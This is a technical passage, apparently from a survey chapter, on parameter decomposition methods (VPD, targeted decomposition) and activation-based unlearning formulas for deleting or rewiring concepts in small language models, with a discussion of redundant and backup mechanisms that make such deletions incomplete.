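Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), introduced by Bushnaq and colleagues in 2026, keeps most of SPD's design and fixes two further faults. First, random ablations rarely hit the worst combination of pieces. Without adversarial training, a decomposition could look sound even though ablating some combination of supposedly unneeded pieces made the model's predictions worse than random guesses. Second, nothing in SPD favored separating two unrelated jobs that fit into a single rank-one piece.

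VPD trains a decomposition in these steps:

1. Give each weight matrix $W$ a fixed number of subcomponents $U_cV_c^\top$.
2. Compute the remainder component, $\Delta=W-\sum_c U_cV_c^\top$. With it included, the pieces add up to $W$ exactly at every moment of training.
3. Run the original network on a batch of text. From its activations, a second network predicts a causal importance $g_c$ for every subcomponent at every token. The remainder always has importance 0, so the model has to work without it.
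4. Choose a number $r_c$ between 0 and 1 for each piece, and compute its mask, $m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c$.
5. Build the masked matrix $W'=\sum_c m_cU_cV_c^\top+m_\Delta\Delta$ separately at each token, run the network with it, and measure the KL divergence from the original output.
6. Update the subcomponents and the importance network to lower the total loss. The original weights stay frozen.

A piece with importance 1 always has a mask of 1, so it stays fully on. A piece with importance 0 can have any mask from 0 to 1. A piece with importance 0.3 and $r_c=0.5$ has a mask of 0.65.

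The importance network is itself a transformer. Its published settings imply about 540 million weights, roughly 19 times as many as the weights it helps to decompose. It processes the text in both directions, so a score can depend on later words. At the token "numpy", for example, it could score a subcomponent highly only if the program later requires the abbreviation.

VPD chooses the numbers $r_c$ in two ways. For random masks, it draws them uniformly for a random selection of the weight matrices. For adversarial masks, an optimizer adjusts them by gradient ascent to maximize the divergence, while the decomposition is trained to minimize it.

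An adversary that could tune its masks to a single text would be too strict a test. In a network with superposition, many inactive pieces each add a little noise, and most of it cancels out. The adversary could keep only the pieces whose noise pushes the output in the same direction, which would change the output even if the decomposition were good. VPD therefore carries the adversarial masks over from one batch to the next during training, and for evaluation it finds one set of masks for all the texts in a batch.

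Bushnaq and colleagues justify this with an example about unlearning. Someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology would pick one mask and apply it to every input. That mask is very unlikely to match the noise in some unrelated text. But if the decomposition is systematically wrong, the mask might damage many unrelated texts, and the adversary should find this kind of fault.

### The five loss terms

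| Loss term | What it penalizes | Weight in the total |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Divergence under adversarial masks | 0.5 |
| Random reconstruction | Divergence under random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | High importance scores | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that matter on many tokens | 0.0001 |
| Remainder size | The mean squared entry of $\Delta$ | 10,000,000 |

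The weights differ so much because the quantities differ greatly in size. For example, the mean squared entry of the remainder was only about 0.0000024 at the end of training.

The two minimality terms use the same sum. For a batch of $N$ tokens, let $s_c=\sum g_c^{\,p}$ be a subcomponent's total importance over all of them. Then

$$L_{\text{importance}}=\frac1N\sum_c s_c,\qquad L_{\text{frequency}}=\frac1N\sum_c s_c\log_2(1+s_c)$$

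The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. When $p$ is small, the sum is close to the number of tokens on which a subcomponent has any importance.

The frequency term favors giving unrelated jobs to separate subcomponents. Suppose one subcomponent has importance 1 on eight tokens where it helps to produce "np", and on eight others where it does something unrelated. Splitting it into two subcomponents, one for each job, leaves the total importance at 16, so the importance term doesn't change. But the frequency term, before dividing by $N$, falls from $16\log_2 17\approx65$ to $2\times8\log_2 9\approx51$, so splitting lowers the loss.

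Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this problem in some of their decompositions. Certain subcomponents seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when the value they read was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative.

### Why every combination has to work

It might seem enough to switch off all the unneeded pieces at once and check that the output stays the same. Bushnaq and colleagues show with a counterexample that it isn't. For every training text $x$, invent a component $\theta_x$ that reproduces the network's output on that text when used alone:

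$$f(x\mid\theta_x)=f(x\mid\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's real weights. The component $\theta_x$ has importance 1 on $x$ and 0 on every other text. One last component makes the total equal to $\theta$ and has importance 0 everywhere.

The components now add up to the real weights, each text needs only one of them, and switching off all the others leaves the output perfect, but they are just a lookup table of the training data. Building the table requires the network's weights only to compute the last component, and the table would be useless on new text. Requiring every combination to work rules it out, because leaving on some of the other texts' components would generally ruin the output.

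Cancellation causes a smaller version of the same problem. Suppose that on pandas code, piece A raises the score of "np" by 5 and piece B lowers it by 5. Switching off both leaves the score unchanged, so both could count as unneeded there under the weaker test. If A also produces "np" on numpy code, A would look ideal to delete, but deleting it alone would lower the score on pandas code by 5. Under the stricter rule, both pieces count as important on pandas code, so A no longer looks safe to delete.

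This matters for removing concepts because permanently deleting pieces means setting their masks to 0 and leaving all the others at 1, including those of the thousands of pieces not needed for a given text. The weaker test doesn't include this combination. VPD's requirement covers it on every text where the deleted pieces have importance 0, so if the requirement held exactly, the deletion wouldn't change the output on those texts. In practice the requirement holds only approximately, and a longer adversarial search than the one used in training still finds permitted masks that severely disrupt the output.

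### A language model in about 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the four-block transformer described in the first section, which has 67 million parameters including embeddings. They had trained it on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. The decomposition had room for 38,912 subcomponents across the 24 matrices and used 9,972 of them, where "used" means having an average importance above one millionth. On average, 205 subcomponents, about 2% of those in use, had an importance above zero at each token position.

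The table gives the model's loss on held-out text for several mask settings, always without the remainder component. The last column compares each loss with the original model's loss during training. For example, 12% means the masked model predicts text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training compute.

| Masks | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
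| All subcomponents on | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks between importance and 1 | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11% |
| Importance scores used as masks | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only those above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The subcomponents together capture nearly everything the model does. The roughly 205 that count as important on a given token capture much less, so those with importance 0 must still contribute a good deal as a group. An importance of 0 therefore doesn't prove that a subcomponent does nothing. But the lower rows are a harsher test than deletion, which would remove only a few subcomponents and keep the rest, along with the remainder.

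Many subcomponents have a recognizable role. One in an attention layer responds to the word "it", and another to words about position in time, such as "December". To test this more systematically, the researchers gave a language model several texts on which a subcomponent was important, plus one on which it wasn't, and asked the model to find the odd one out. When they ignored importance scores below 0.1, the model did about as well as it did with features from transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that imitate an MLP layer using a few active features at a time.

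Attention subcomponents can span more than one head, and in the second block every query and key subcomponent in use does. The pair with the largest weights there makes several heads attend to recent tokens. One of the pair is important on 97% of tokens and the other on nearly 100%. The numpy completion probably depends on something similar to carry the library's name forward. Anyone looking at the scores would see at once that deleting such a subcomponent is a bad idea.

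The paper also includes a small deletion test. On a short prompt that opens an angle bracket, the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Ablating one MLP subcomponent lowers this to 0.158, ablating another lowers it to 0.243, and ablating both lowers it to 0.046. The model then favors other closing symbols, such as a round bracket. Two of the roughly 10,000 subcomponents therefore account for much of this prediction, but the test covers a single prompt and doesn't measure side effects.

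The same prompt shows that a short list of parts can be misleading. A set of 14 subcomponents predicts the closing bracket correctly when everything else is off, but fails completely under adversarial masks. For the same symbol one word earlier in the prompt, the researchers used adversarial masks and found a set of 162 subcomponents.

### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the methods by replacing all four MLP layers at once and measuring how much the loss rose. For the same number of active parts, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did, under all three ways of counting parts. However, this test puts transcoders at a disadvantage because they are usually trained to reproduce each layer's activations, whereas VPD is trained on the model's final output.

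When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD lost its lead over them. The best transcoders raised the loss by only 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD. But the researchers had trained these transcoders with each layer receiving the original model's activations. When each layer instead received the slightly wrong output of the replaced layers before it, the transcoders' loss increase rose to about 2.9 to 3.5, while VPD's stayed in the same range.

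The stability seems more relevant to deletion than the best score does. Deleting something from an early layer changes the inputs to every later layer, so a description of the later layers that holds only for the original activations could be wrong for the edited model. VPD's masked matrices also keep the network's architecture and nonlinearities, so deleting a component edits the network itself, whereas removing a feature from a transcoder edits only an approximation of the network.

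VPD also avoids feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary breaks a broad feature into several narrow ones. Splitting would make deletion harder, because an editor would have to find every fragment of the concept. When the researchers varied the number of slots from half to four times the original, VPD kept using 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents (counting only those active at least once in a million tokens), whereas the transcoders used nearly every extra slot. Although VPD's count is stable, the subcomponents themselves only partly match between runs with different random seeds.

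### Rewriting one subcomponent by hand

Bushnaq and colleagues also used the decomposition to edit the model so that it would complete every emoticon with "o", turning a colon that starts an emoticon into a surprised face. Most colons have nothing to do with emoticons, so the edit had to act on whatever the model uses to distinguish the ones that do.

They found six subcomponents in the second MLP matrix of the third block that respond to the first character of an emoticon, and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They picked one, kept its reading direction $V$, and replaced its writing direction $U$ with one that raises the score of "o":

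$$W'=W-\left(U+\alpha\,\frac{u_o}{\|u_o\|}\right)V^\top$$

Here $u_o$ is the direction that the unembedding matrix uses to score "o", and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The edit has a minus sign because this subcomponent reads a negative value when it fires, so the two negatives cancel and the score of "o" rises.

For comparison, the researchers trained low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the same weight matrix. They trained the adapters to predict "o" after the start of an emoticon and to leave the other predictions alone. Each training example was one emoticon with the 20 tokens on either side. They then compared how strongly each edit promoted "o" with how much it disturbed predictions, both on the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon and on all tokens in the dataset where the chosen subcomponent wasn't important.

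The hand edit worked, but training usually worked better. Adapters trained on 10 examples beat the edit on nearby text but not across the whole dataset, and adapters trained on 947 examples beat it on both. Bushnaq and colleagues call the result very preliminary and the example cherry-picked. They chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents used only for them. They also tried only the simplest kind of edit. The new direction passes through one more block before the output, which may cause some of the side effects, and a more careful choice of direction might avoid them.

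In this comparison, the adapters also relied on the decomposition, which supplied their training examples. The researchers found the emoticons by looking for tokens on which the chosen subcomponent was important. This suggests that a decomposition could also be used to find examples of a concept for ordinary training. Finding the emoticons this way leaves a gap in the evaluation, because the test counts any emoticons the subcomponent misses as text that the edit should leave alone.

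### From rewriting to deletion

With $\alpha=0$, the formula for the emoticon edit deletes the subcomponent, giving $W'=W-UV^\top$. But deleting a behavior is harder than redirecting it. A strong push towards "o" can outweigh what the other five emoticon subcomponents write. If the edit only deleted one of the six, the model might still use the other five to complete emoticons much as before. Removing emoticons would require finding all the subcomponents involved, possibly in several matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues have a method for grouping subcomponents that tend to be important on the same tokens, but they hadn't tuned it carefully and rarely used it.

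Importance scores can also miss a backup. If either of two pieces is enough to produce "np", VPD can give one an importance of 1 and the other 0, since the output stays the same as long as the first piece is on. If an editor deletes only the important piece, the model will still write "np" using the backup. So the scores are better for predicting which texts a deletion will leave unaffected than for showing that it will remove the concept.

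The emoticon result also gives no reason to prefer hand edits when good training examples are easy to get. Bushnaq and colleagues think hand edits are more promising when labeled data is scarce or when people need to understand what an edit does.

However, the decomposition requires a lot of compute just to remove one concept from a tiny model. Its training run covered about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of what the model had trained on, and each step also had to run the much larger importance network and search for adversarial masks. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing a model on only the relevant part of the data, which would miss most of the model's subcomponents but might take much less compute for a narrow edit.

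## Decomposing only the weights that a chosen behavior uses

Removing the "np" completion requires finding only the few pieces of the weights that produce it, but a full decomposition uses nearly all its compute on other pieces. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore decompose only the weights that a chosen set of inputs uses. They call these inputs the target data and the method targeted parameter decomposition. The target data can range from a single prompt to all the text in one programming language.

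### Why the target data alone aren't enough

An obvious shortcut is to run an ordinary decomposition on only the target data. Christensen and Smith did this in GPT-2-small with two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and the other about Tiger Woods and golf. They found 96 active subcomponents and suppressed some in the first MLP layer, two specific to Bryant's name and one to the token "Woods". The edits had less effect on 100 other facts. The model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked in reverse to name golf's most famous athlete.

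Two sentences leave most of the model's weights unused, so training can write a mechanism into them that the original model doesn't have. For example, a few pieces in the last layer could output "golf" directly. To discourage this, Christensen and Smith used the decomposed weights in only a random selection of layers at a time and the original weights in the rest, so that a new mechanism couldn't rely on any one layer.

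Even without cheating, the target data don't fully determine the pieces. Take the toy network that compresses five features into two numbers. Its first matrix has one column $w_i$ for each feature, and suppose that only feature 2 ever occurs in the target data. Two candidate pieces both write $w_2$ but have different reading directions:

$$V=(0,1,0,0,0),\qquad V'=(3,1,-2,0,1)$$

Both read the same value whenever only feature 2 is active, so they reproduce the network's output perfectly. But deleting the piece with $V'$ changes the output for feature 1 from $w_1$ to $w_1-3w_2$. Requiring the pieces to add up to the original matrix doesn't prevent this, because inactive pieces can contain the opposite numbers and cancel the error until someone deletes the active piece.

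Vigouroux and Sharkey found this pattern when they decomposed the toy network on one feature alone. The active piece was correct for that feature and arbitrary for the other four, and many inactive pieces had nonzero weights for those four.

### Two streams of text

Targeted decomposition adds a second stream of ordinary text from the model's training data. Each training step uses one batch from each stream, and both batches are the same size. The subcomponents and their importance scores work as in VPD, the adversarial method from the previous section. The main change is in how the method treats the remainder component:

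| | Target text | Other text |
|---|---|---|
| Mask of the remainder | Anywhere from 0 to 1, chosen to do the most harm | Always 1 |
| Masks of the subcomponents | Between importance and 1, chosen to do the most harm or at random | Between importance and 1, at random |
| Penalty on importance | Normal | Double |

On target text, the remainder may be off, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the output by themselves. On other text, the remainder is always on and is not penalized, so anything the network uses only on other text ends up there. A mechanism that the network uses on both kinds of text has to be in a subcomponent, which then gets a high importance on both.

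The second stream also fixes the arbitrary reading directions. Suppose training has found the piece with $V'$, and the remainder contains the numbers that cancel its errors. If feature 1 is active and the piece's mask is 0.5, only half of the piece cancels against the remainder, and the output is wrong by $-1.5\,w_2$. Training could avoid this error by giving the piece a high importance on feature 1, but that would increase the penalty. Changing the 3 in $V'$ to 0 removes the error without increasing the penalty, so the piece moves towards $V$.

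In the toy network, targeting feature 2 gave one subcomponent in each matrix. The subcomponents in the first and last matrices were similar to those from a full decomposition. The middle matrix is an identity matrix, which passes two numbers through unchanged for all five features. The method found only the subcomponent that carries feature 2's direction. Deleting it would also damage the other features, because their directions overlap with feature 2's, so it is better to delete the subcomponent in the first or last matrix. When Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted three features at once, they recovered the whole identity matrix.

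They also tested the larger toy network that computes 100 simple functions. A full decomposition needs at least 100 subcomponent slots in each matrix and about 2,500 training steps. Targeting three of the functions took about 500 steps and worked with as few as five slots per matrix. The method found exactly three mechanisms in the matrix leading into the neurons.

### What changes when the target is two prompts

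For their first test on a language model, Vigouroux and Sharkey used the four-block transformer that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed in full. They targeted only two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", and ran the method on each prompt separately and on both together. The joint run found 77 subcomponents, of which 69 closely matched ones from the separate runs: 18 matched only the numpy run, 19 only the pandas run and 32 both. Two joint runs with different random seeds also agreed well, especially on reading directions. The writing directions in the query and key matrices agreed less, perhaps because a query and a key can both change direction and still match each other.

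In the full decomposition, the same two prompts activate at least 1,708 subcomponents. The counts differ partly because a narrow target lets the method merge separate pieces. If two pieces in one matrix always occur together in the target data, and the values they read never change, a single piece can write the sum of their outputs. The two original pieces may have different functions in other text, but the method can't detect this from two short prompts. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore advise choosing target data varied enough to separate the mechanisms of interest without activating too many others.

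### Deleting the completions

The deletion experiment used a larger transformer with 12 blocks and 85 million weights, excluding embeddings. The decomposition found 248 subcomponents. Based on the published settings, it processed at most about 250 million tokens of general text, compared with 13 billion for the full decomposition of the smaller model.

They then ablated each of the 248 subcomponents individually. For each ablation, they measured the largest divergence on each of the two prompts and the 99th-percentile divergence on general text that contained neither prompt.

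Some subcomponents affected only the numpy prompt, some only the pandas prompt, and some both. Every subcomponent affected at least one prompt because the remainder had absorbed everything that neither prompt needed. Some of those that affected both also mattered for a lot of other text, such as the ones active at the start of every line. In the earlier three-component example, these would correspond to the attention head H and the general neuron G, which an editor should leave alone, while the subcomponents that affect only one prompt would correspond to the neuron N.

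Deleting the numpy-only or pandas-only subcomponents completely suppressed the corresponding completion. On other text, the divergence stayed below 0.01, roughly the effect of lowering a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.85. Vigouroux and Sharkey also decomposed the model on the two prompts alone, without the second stream or the remainder. This decomposition also reproduced the completions, but deleting any one of its subcomponents had heavy side effects. The second stream and the remainder therefore made the deletion precise.

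The experiment meets only part of the standard for removal set out in the first section. It suppresses "np" completely, rather than only to the level of a model retrained without the completion. Vigouroux and Sharkey report no relearning test and don't test whether the model still understands "np.array" later in a program.

### Making numpy complete as "pd"

An editor can rewire a subcomponent instead of deleting it, as in the emoticon edit. Vigouroux and Sharkey picked two pairs of subcomponents in block 9. Each pair has one subcomponent for numpy and one for pandas. The first pair is in the attention layer's value matrix and copies information from the library's name to the token "as". The second pair is in the MLP matrix that writes to the residual stream.

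Within each pair, they kept the reading directions and swapped the writing directions. They also rescaled them, because the two subcomponents read values of different sizes. If the numpy subcomponent reads $r_{\text{np}}$ on its prompt and the pandas one reads $r_{\text{pd}}$ on its own, the numpy subcomponent's new writing direction would be

$$U'_{\text{np}}=\frac{r_{\text{pd}}}{r_{\text{np}}}\,U_{\text{pd}}$$

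On the numpy prompt it then writes $r_{\text{np}}U'_{\text{np}}=r_{\text{pd}}U_{\text{pd}}$, exactly what the pandas subcomponent used to write on the pandas prompt.

The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including inside real programs. The divergence stayed below 0.1 on most other tokens, a looser limit than for the deletion. Predictions also hardly changed in unrelated places where the original model predicted "np" or "pd", so the edit had changed which abbreviation the model linked to each library while leaving it able to predict both abbreviations elsewhere.

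The swap is stronger evidence than the deletion that the pieces match the model's own mechanism, because the decomposition is trained to produce pieces that can be switched off safely, not pieces that can be rewired. Vigouroux and Sharkey tried the swap only on these two pairs, which they had chosen in advance as promising, so it isn't clear how often it would work.

### A whole programming language

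CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, is a much broader target. Vigouroux and Sharkey returned to the four-block model and targeted the CSS files from its training data. They removed the comments because these would have brought in mechanisms for plain English.

The decomposition took about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition and reconstructed the model's output at least as accurately. It found 1,638 subcomponents, about 90 of them active at a time, compared with 9,972 in the full decomposition. A model made only of these 1,638 had an average divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and 2 or more on every other language tested. It mostly predicted "the" on English and "count" on Python. The extracted model is only a rough copy even on CSS, since a divergence of 0.6 is about the same as lowering a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.38.

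Extracting an ability in this way is easier than deleting it. Many of the 1,638 subcomponents also help with other text, so deleting all of them would damage much more than CSS. Vigouroux and Sharkey instead made a shortlist of subcomponents that are active often on CSS and rarely on general text, and inspected them by hand. Several had a clear role:

- One in the first block helps predict the hyphen after a CSS keyword. It also activates in some HTML and Python files, but only where they contain snippets of CSS.
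- One in the last block helps predict a unit such as "px" or "%" after a number.
- Another in the last block is active on indentation in CSS but not in Python.

The last example suggests that the subcomponent depends on the surrounding language as well as the spaces, though Vigouroux and Sharkey do not explain how.

Deleting any one of the three pieces made the model worse at CSS and did not affect its performance in other languages, so parts of a broad ability can have their own weights. But the deletions were tested one at a time, and a model missing one piece can still write most CSS. It is unknown how much of the ability would be lost if the whole shortlist were deleted, or how much of it depends on weights that other languages need. A preliminary check suggests that the remainder contains some backup mechanisms for CSS.

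### One number for German

*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a post from the AI company Goodfire, describes attempts to remove a natural language from the same small model using the full decomposition instead of a targeted one. The first attempt rescaled the 16 subcomponents ranked most specific to German. This often ruined French, Spanish and Italian as well because, according to the automated labels, most of the 16 were about foreign languages in general.

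Only one subcomponent had a label that mentioned German and no other language. The second attempt trained a single number, the factor that multiplies this subcomponent. About four tokens of German text were enough to reduce the model's German predictions to the level of random guessing, with little damage to English. Low-rank adapters needed about 32 tokens for the same result. Predictions in French and Spanish also got only slightly worse, although the training had protected only English. Italian predictions were damaged more, and a closer look at the subcomponent suggested that its label was incomplete.

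The comparison in tokens makes the method look better than it is, as the post acknowledges, because the decomposition had already processed a lot of German text. The best solution made the factor negative, so the edit reversed the subcomponent instead of deleting it. As with the single feature that switched off French, the edit probably disrupts the model when it detects German and leaves most of its knowledge of the language in place.

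### How far the method might stretch

Vigouroux and Sharkey give four reasons for caution. First, the numpy line was an easy target. Second, the pieces describe only what the target data exercise, so if the data leave out some of the ways a concept appears, the decomposition will miss the weights that handle them. Third, if a network has several mechanisms for the same task, the decomposition may capture only some of them. Fourth, even the 12-block model is only about the size of GPT-2-small, and larger models may have problems that nobody has seen yet.

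There is some evidence that VPD works less well on larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied VPD to one matrix in each of three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. A language model was shown five texts, four of which activated the same component, and had to pick out the fifth. It was right 37% of the time for VPD components from GPT-2-small, but only 20% and 22% of the time for those from the two larger models. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. In all three models, deleting the components that most affected a chosen feature was no more precise than deleting random components.

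Cao and colleagues' own method did better. When aimed at a single feature, its edits were 2.7 to 6.7 times as precise as random ones. The method ties each weight component to one activation feature, as in a sparse autoencoder, and trains the components to reproduce the output of their own matrix instead of the model's final output. However, VPD normally decomposes all of a model's matrices together, so testing it on single matrices may understate what it can do. Cao and colleagues didn't test the targeted version.

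### Splitting a matrix by each concept's activations

Targeted decomposition still requires training the components. *AI Engram* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a formula to calculate the part of a weight matrix $W$ that belongs to a concept. This part, $W^+$, is meant to do what $W$ does on the concept's inputs and nothing on other inputs. The title borrows the neuroscience term for the physical trace of a memory.

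Let the columns of $X^+$ be the activations that enter the matrix on text about the concept, and those of $X^-$ the activations on reference text. The method minimizes

$$\|(W-W^+)X^+\|^2+\|W^+X^-\|^2$$

and the solution is

$$W^+=W\,\Sigma^+\,(\Sigma^++\Sigma^-)^{\dagger},\qquad \Sigma^\pm=X^\pm X^{\pm\top}$$

The symbol † stands for the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when that inverse exists. To remove the concept, one replaces $W$ with $W-\alpha W^+$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit.

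We can try this on the two-by-two matrix from the first section, with $(1,-1)$ as the numpy input and $(1,1)$ as the pandas input:

$$\Sigma^+=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad \Sigma^-=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad W^+=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix}\cdot\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

This is exactly the rank-one piece that reads and writes $(1,-1)$. The formula has found the numpy piece without any training.

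The result changes if the reference text also contains the input $(1,0)$, which overlaps with the inputs for both numpy and pandas. With $\alpha=1$, the edit removes only five-sixths of the output for numpy. It also changes the output for $(1,0)$ from $(2,1)$ to about $(1.33,\,1.67)$, and for pandas from $(2,4)$ to about $(2.33,\,3.67)$. So where a concept shares directions with other text, the edit removes the concept only partly and also changes the outputs for that text. Kwon and colleagues saw this side effect in an image classifier with 100 classes. Removing a class lowered accuracy on closely related classes by 0.8 percentage points on average and hardly affected the rest.

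The method analyzes each matrix separately and uses only the matrix's inputs, so it doesn't show whether a direction matters for the model's final output. It also requires someone to supply text for every concept, whereas parameter decomposition can find mechanisms that nobody named in advance.

The formula also treats the model as if it had started from zero weights, so $W^+$ is a share of everything the matrix does on the concept's text, including general language processing. Kwon and colleagues accept that this differs from what the model learned about the concept during training. They tried using only the change in the weights from fine-tuning, but the overall score on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, fell from 0.82 to 0.45. They attribute the drop to the layers' dependence on one another, which the simple formula ignores when it is applied only to that change.

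### How well the formula unlearns

On CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset with ten classes, Kwon and colleagues removed one class and compared the edited classifier's accuracy with that of a retrained one. On a scale where 1 means identical accuracy, AI Engram scored 0.984 and the best competing method 0.956. They chose the edit strength and the other methods' settings to maximize this score. Tuning this way requires a retrained model, which is usually unavailable in practice. At the default strength of 1, AI Engram scored 0.930.

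On TOFU, they removed 10% of the authors from Llama-3.2-1B. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better:

| Method | Forgetting | Utility | Privacy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Engram | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| NPO | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| SimNPO | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| RMU | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

AI Engram made the model forget the most, but its privacy score was far below those of NPO and SimNPO. That score measures how hard it is to tell the edited model from a retrained one by its predictions on the forgotten text, so AI Engram's edit can still be detected. The method's main advantage is efficiency, since it needs only one pass over the data and about two minutes. Kwon and colleagues estimate that it uses about a thirtieth of the compute of training-based methods. After that pass, an editor can subtract any combination of concepts without further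 training.

The TOFU result used a different edit strength for each matrix, in proportion to the relative size of $W^+$. This size was largest in the query and key matrices and in the MLP layers' gate matrices, which scale the activity of each neuron. Editing only these matrices gave the same overall score of 0.82, while editing all the other matrices instead gave 0.24. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the memory is in these matrices. But query, key and gate matrices control where attention goes and which neurons fire. The vectors that neurons write are in another matrix, which this edit did not change. An edit that only blocked access to the facts could therefore produce the same scores.

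Other methods also calculate an edit from activations. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) subtracts a matrix's response to the main directions in hazardous text, after removing any part that would affect a protected set of harmless directions. In *Unmerge*, Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026) weaken the edit more along directions that overlap more with retained data. In a preliminary test on TOFU with a 3-billion-parameter model, their method reached a forget quality of 0.13, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Its utility was 0.63, compared with 0.65 for a model never trained on the data to be forgotten.

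Tang and colleagues also measured the overlap layer by layer in an image classifier that had to forget several kinds of tree. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.8 to 1.0 in the early layers and about 0.4 to 0.6 in the last block of layers. When the first 35 or 40 convolutional layers were left unedited, the classifier still forgot the trees, and its accuracy on other images improved by 2 to 5 percentage points.

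Their method did almost nothing when the images to forget were chosen at random. Such images share no concept that would distinguish their activations from those of the remaining images, so there is no separate direction to subtract. Measuring the overlap between the two sets of activations before any edit can reveal requests that this kind of method can't fulfill.

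## Why the components found can be wrong or incomplete

Removing a concept by deleting components requires a complete list of the components involved in it, and each should do only what its label describes. A decomposition can fail to meet either requirement and still reproduce the model's output almost perfectly, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the requirements are met.

### When either of two mechanisms is enough

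Suppose two mechanisms each add 6 to the score of "np" after "import numpy as", and the only rival token has a score of 0. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, gives "np" a probability of $e^s/(e^s+1)$, where $s$ is its total score:

| Mechanisms working | Score of "np" | Probability of "np" | Divergence from the intact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 12 | 0.99999 | 0 |
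| one | 6 | 0.9975 | 0.002 |
| neither | 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

Ablating either mechanism alone gives a divergence of 0.002, so an editor who tests them one at a time may conclude that neither matters. Ablating both gives 0.69, about 140 times the sum of the separate effects. Gradients are even more misleading because the probability curve is so flat near 1. The gradient estimate of the fall in probability from losing one mechanism is about 0.00004, while the true fall is 0.0025.

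Each ablation lowers the raw score by 6, so comparing raw scores would reveal the problem here. But VPD compares probabilities, and giving one of the two mechanisms an importance of 0 adds only 0.002 to the divergence. Vigouroux and Sharkey expect the penalty on importance to switch off as many redundant mechanisms as possible. In their targeted version, those mechanisms end up in the remainder component, where someone editing the network wouldn't see them.

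### Backups and counterweights

A backup may also do nothing until the main mechanism fails, in which case the raw scores don't reveal it either. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies a well-known case in GPT-2-small. In a sentence where Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads write that name to the output. Mary's lead over John is originally 2.57, and ablating all three heads changes it by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensate. Ablating the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

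They also prove that tests on the intact model can't always find such backups. They construct a model with two components, one a dormant backup and the other irrelevant, that have the same activations, the same gradients and the same effect when ablated alone. Any score based on these measurements has to rate the two equally. Their own method, CoAx, therefore measures each candidate $u$ twice, with the main set $S$ working and with it ablated:

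$$\text{score}(u)=\mathcal E(\text{effect of ablating }u\text{ without }S)-\mathcal E(\text{effect of ablating }u\text{ with }S)$$

Here $\mathcal E$ measures the size of the change in the output scores. CoAx scored 0.94 at finding the eight known backups, where 0.5 is a random ranking and 1 is a perfect one. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, CoAx's score fell to 0.40, so the ranking depends on which heads are removed.

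This suggests that someone editing a network should search again after each deletion. But CoAx needs the first set of components as a starting point, and the experiments tested only whole attention heads. CoAx would also miss the two numpy mechanisms above, because each adds 6 whether or not the other works. Finding both kinds of redundancy requires checking the raw scores as well as running a second search.

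Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups switch on at all. They asked four language models whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. They then varied the signal in these core neurons with a dose $\lambda$, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite verdict. For each of 81 directions in later parts of the models, they measured the contribution to the verdict and fitted a straight line:

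$$E(\lambda)=E_0+\gamma\lambda$$

Of the 81 directions, 68 had a clear slope, and the fitted lines predicted results at doses left out of the fit with a typical error of 9% of each direction's range. A backup that switches on when the signal drops below some level would have given a bent line. In 52 cases the slope was negative. Ahmad and colleagues call these directions counterweights, because they push against the core neurons and push less as the core signal weakens. On GPT-2's Mary-and-John task, seven of the ten heads they could test also behaved this way.

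A counterweight can make a component look less important than it is, even when the network has no second copy of the knowledge. If one mechanism adds 6 to the score for "np" and a counterweight subtracts a third of whatever that mechanism adds, the total is 4. Ablating the mechanism then lowers the score by 4 instead of 6, even though nothing else supports "np". A smaller drop than expected is therefore a reason to look for a backup, but not proof that one exists. The study chose directions that write words for true and false and mostly tested one kind of task, so real backups may exist elsewhere. In GPT-2, whatever the reason, "Mary" stays more than 2 points ahead after the three main heads are removed, so an editor would have to change other parts as well.

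### A test for hidden duplicates

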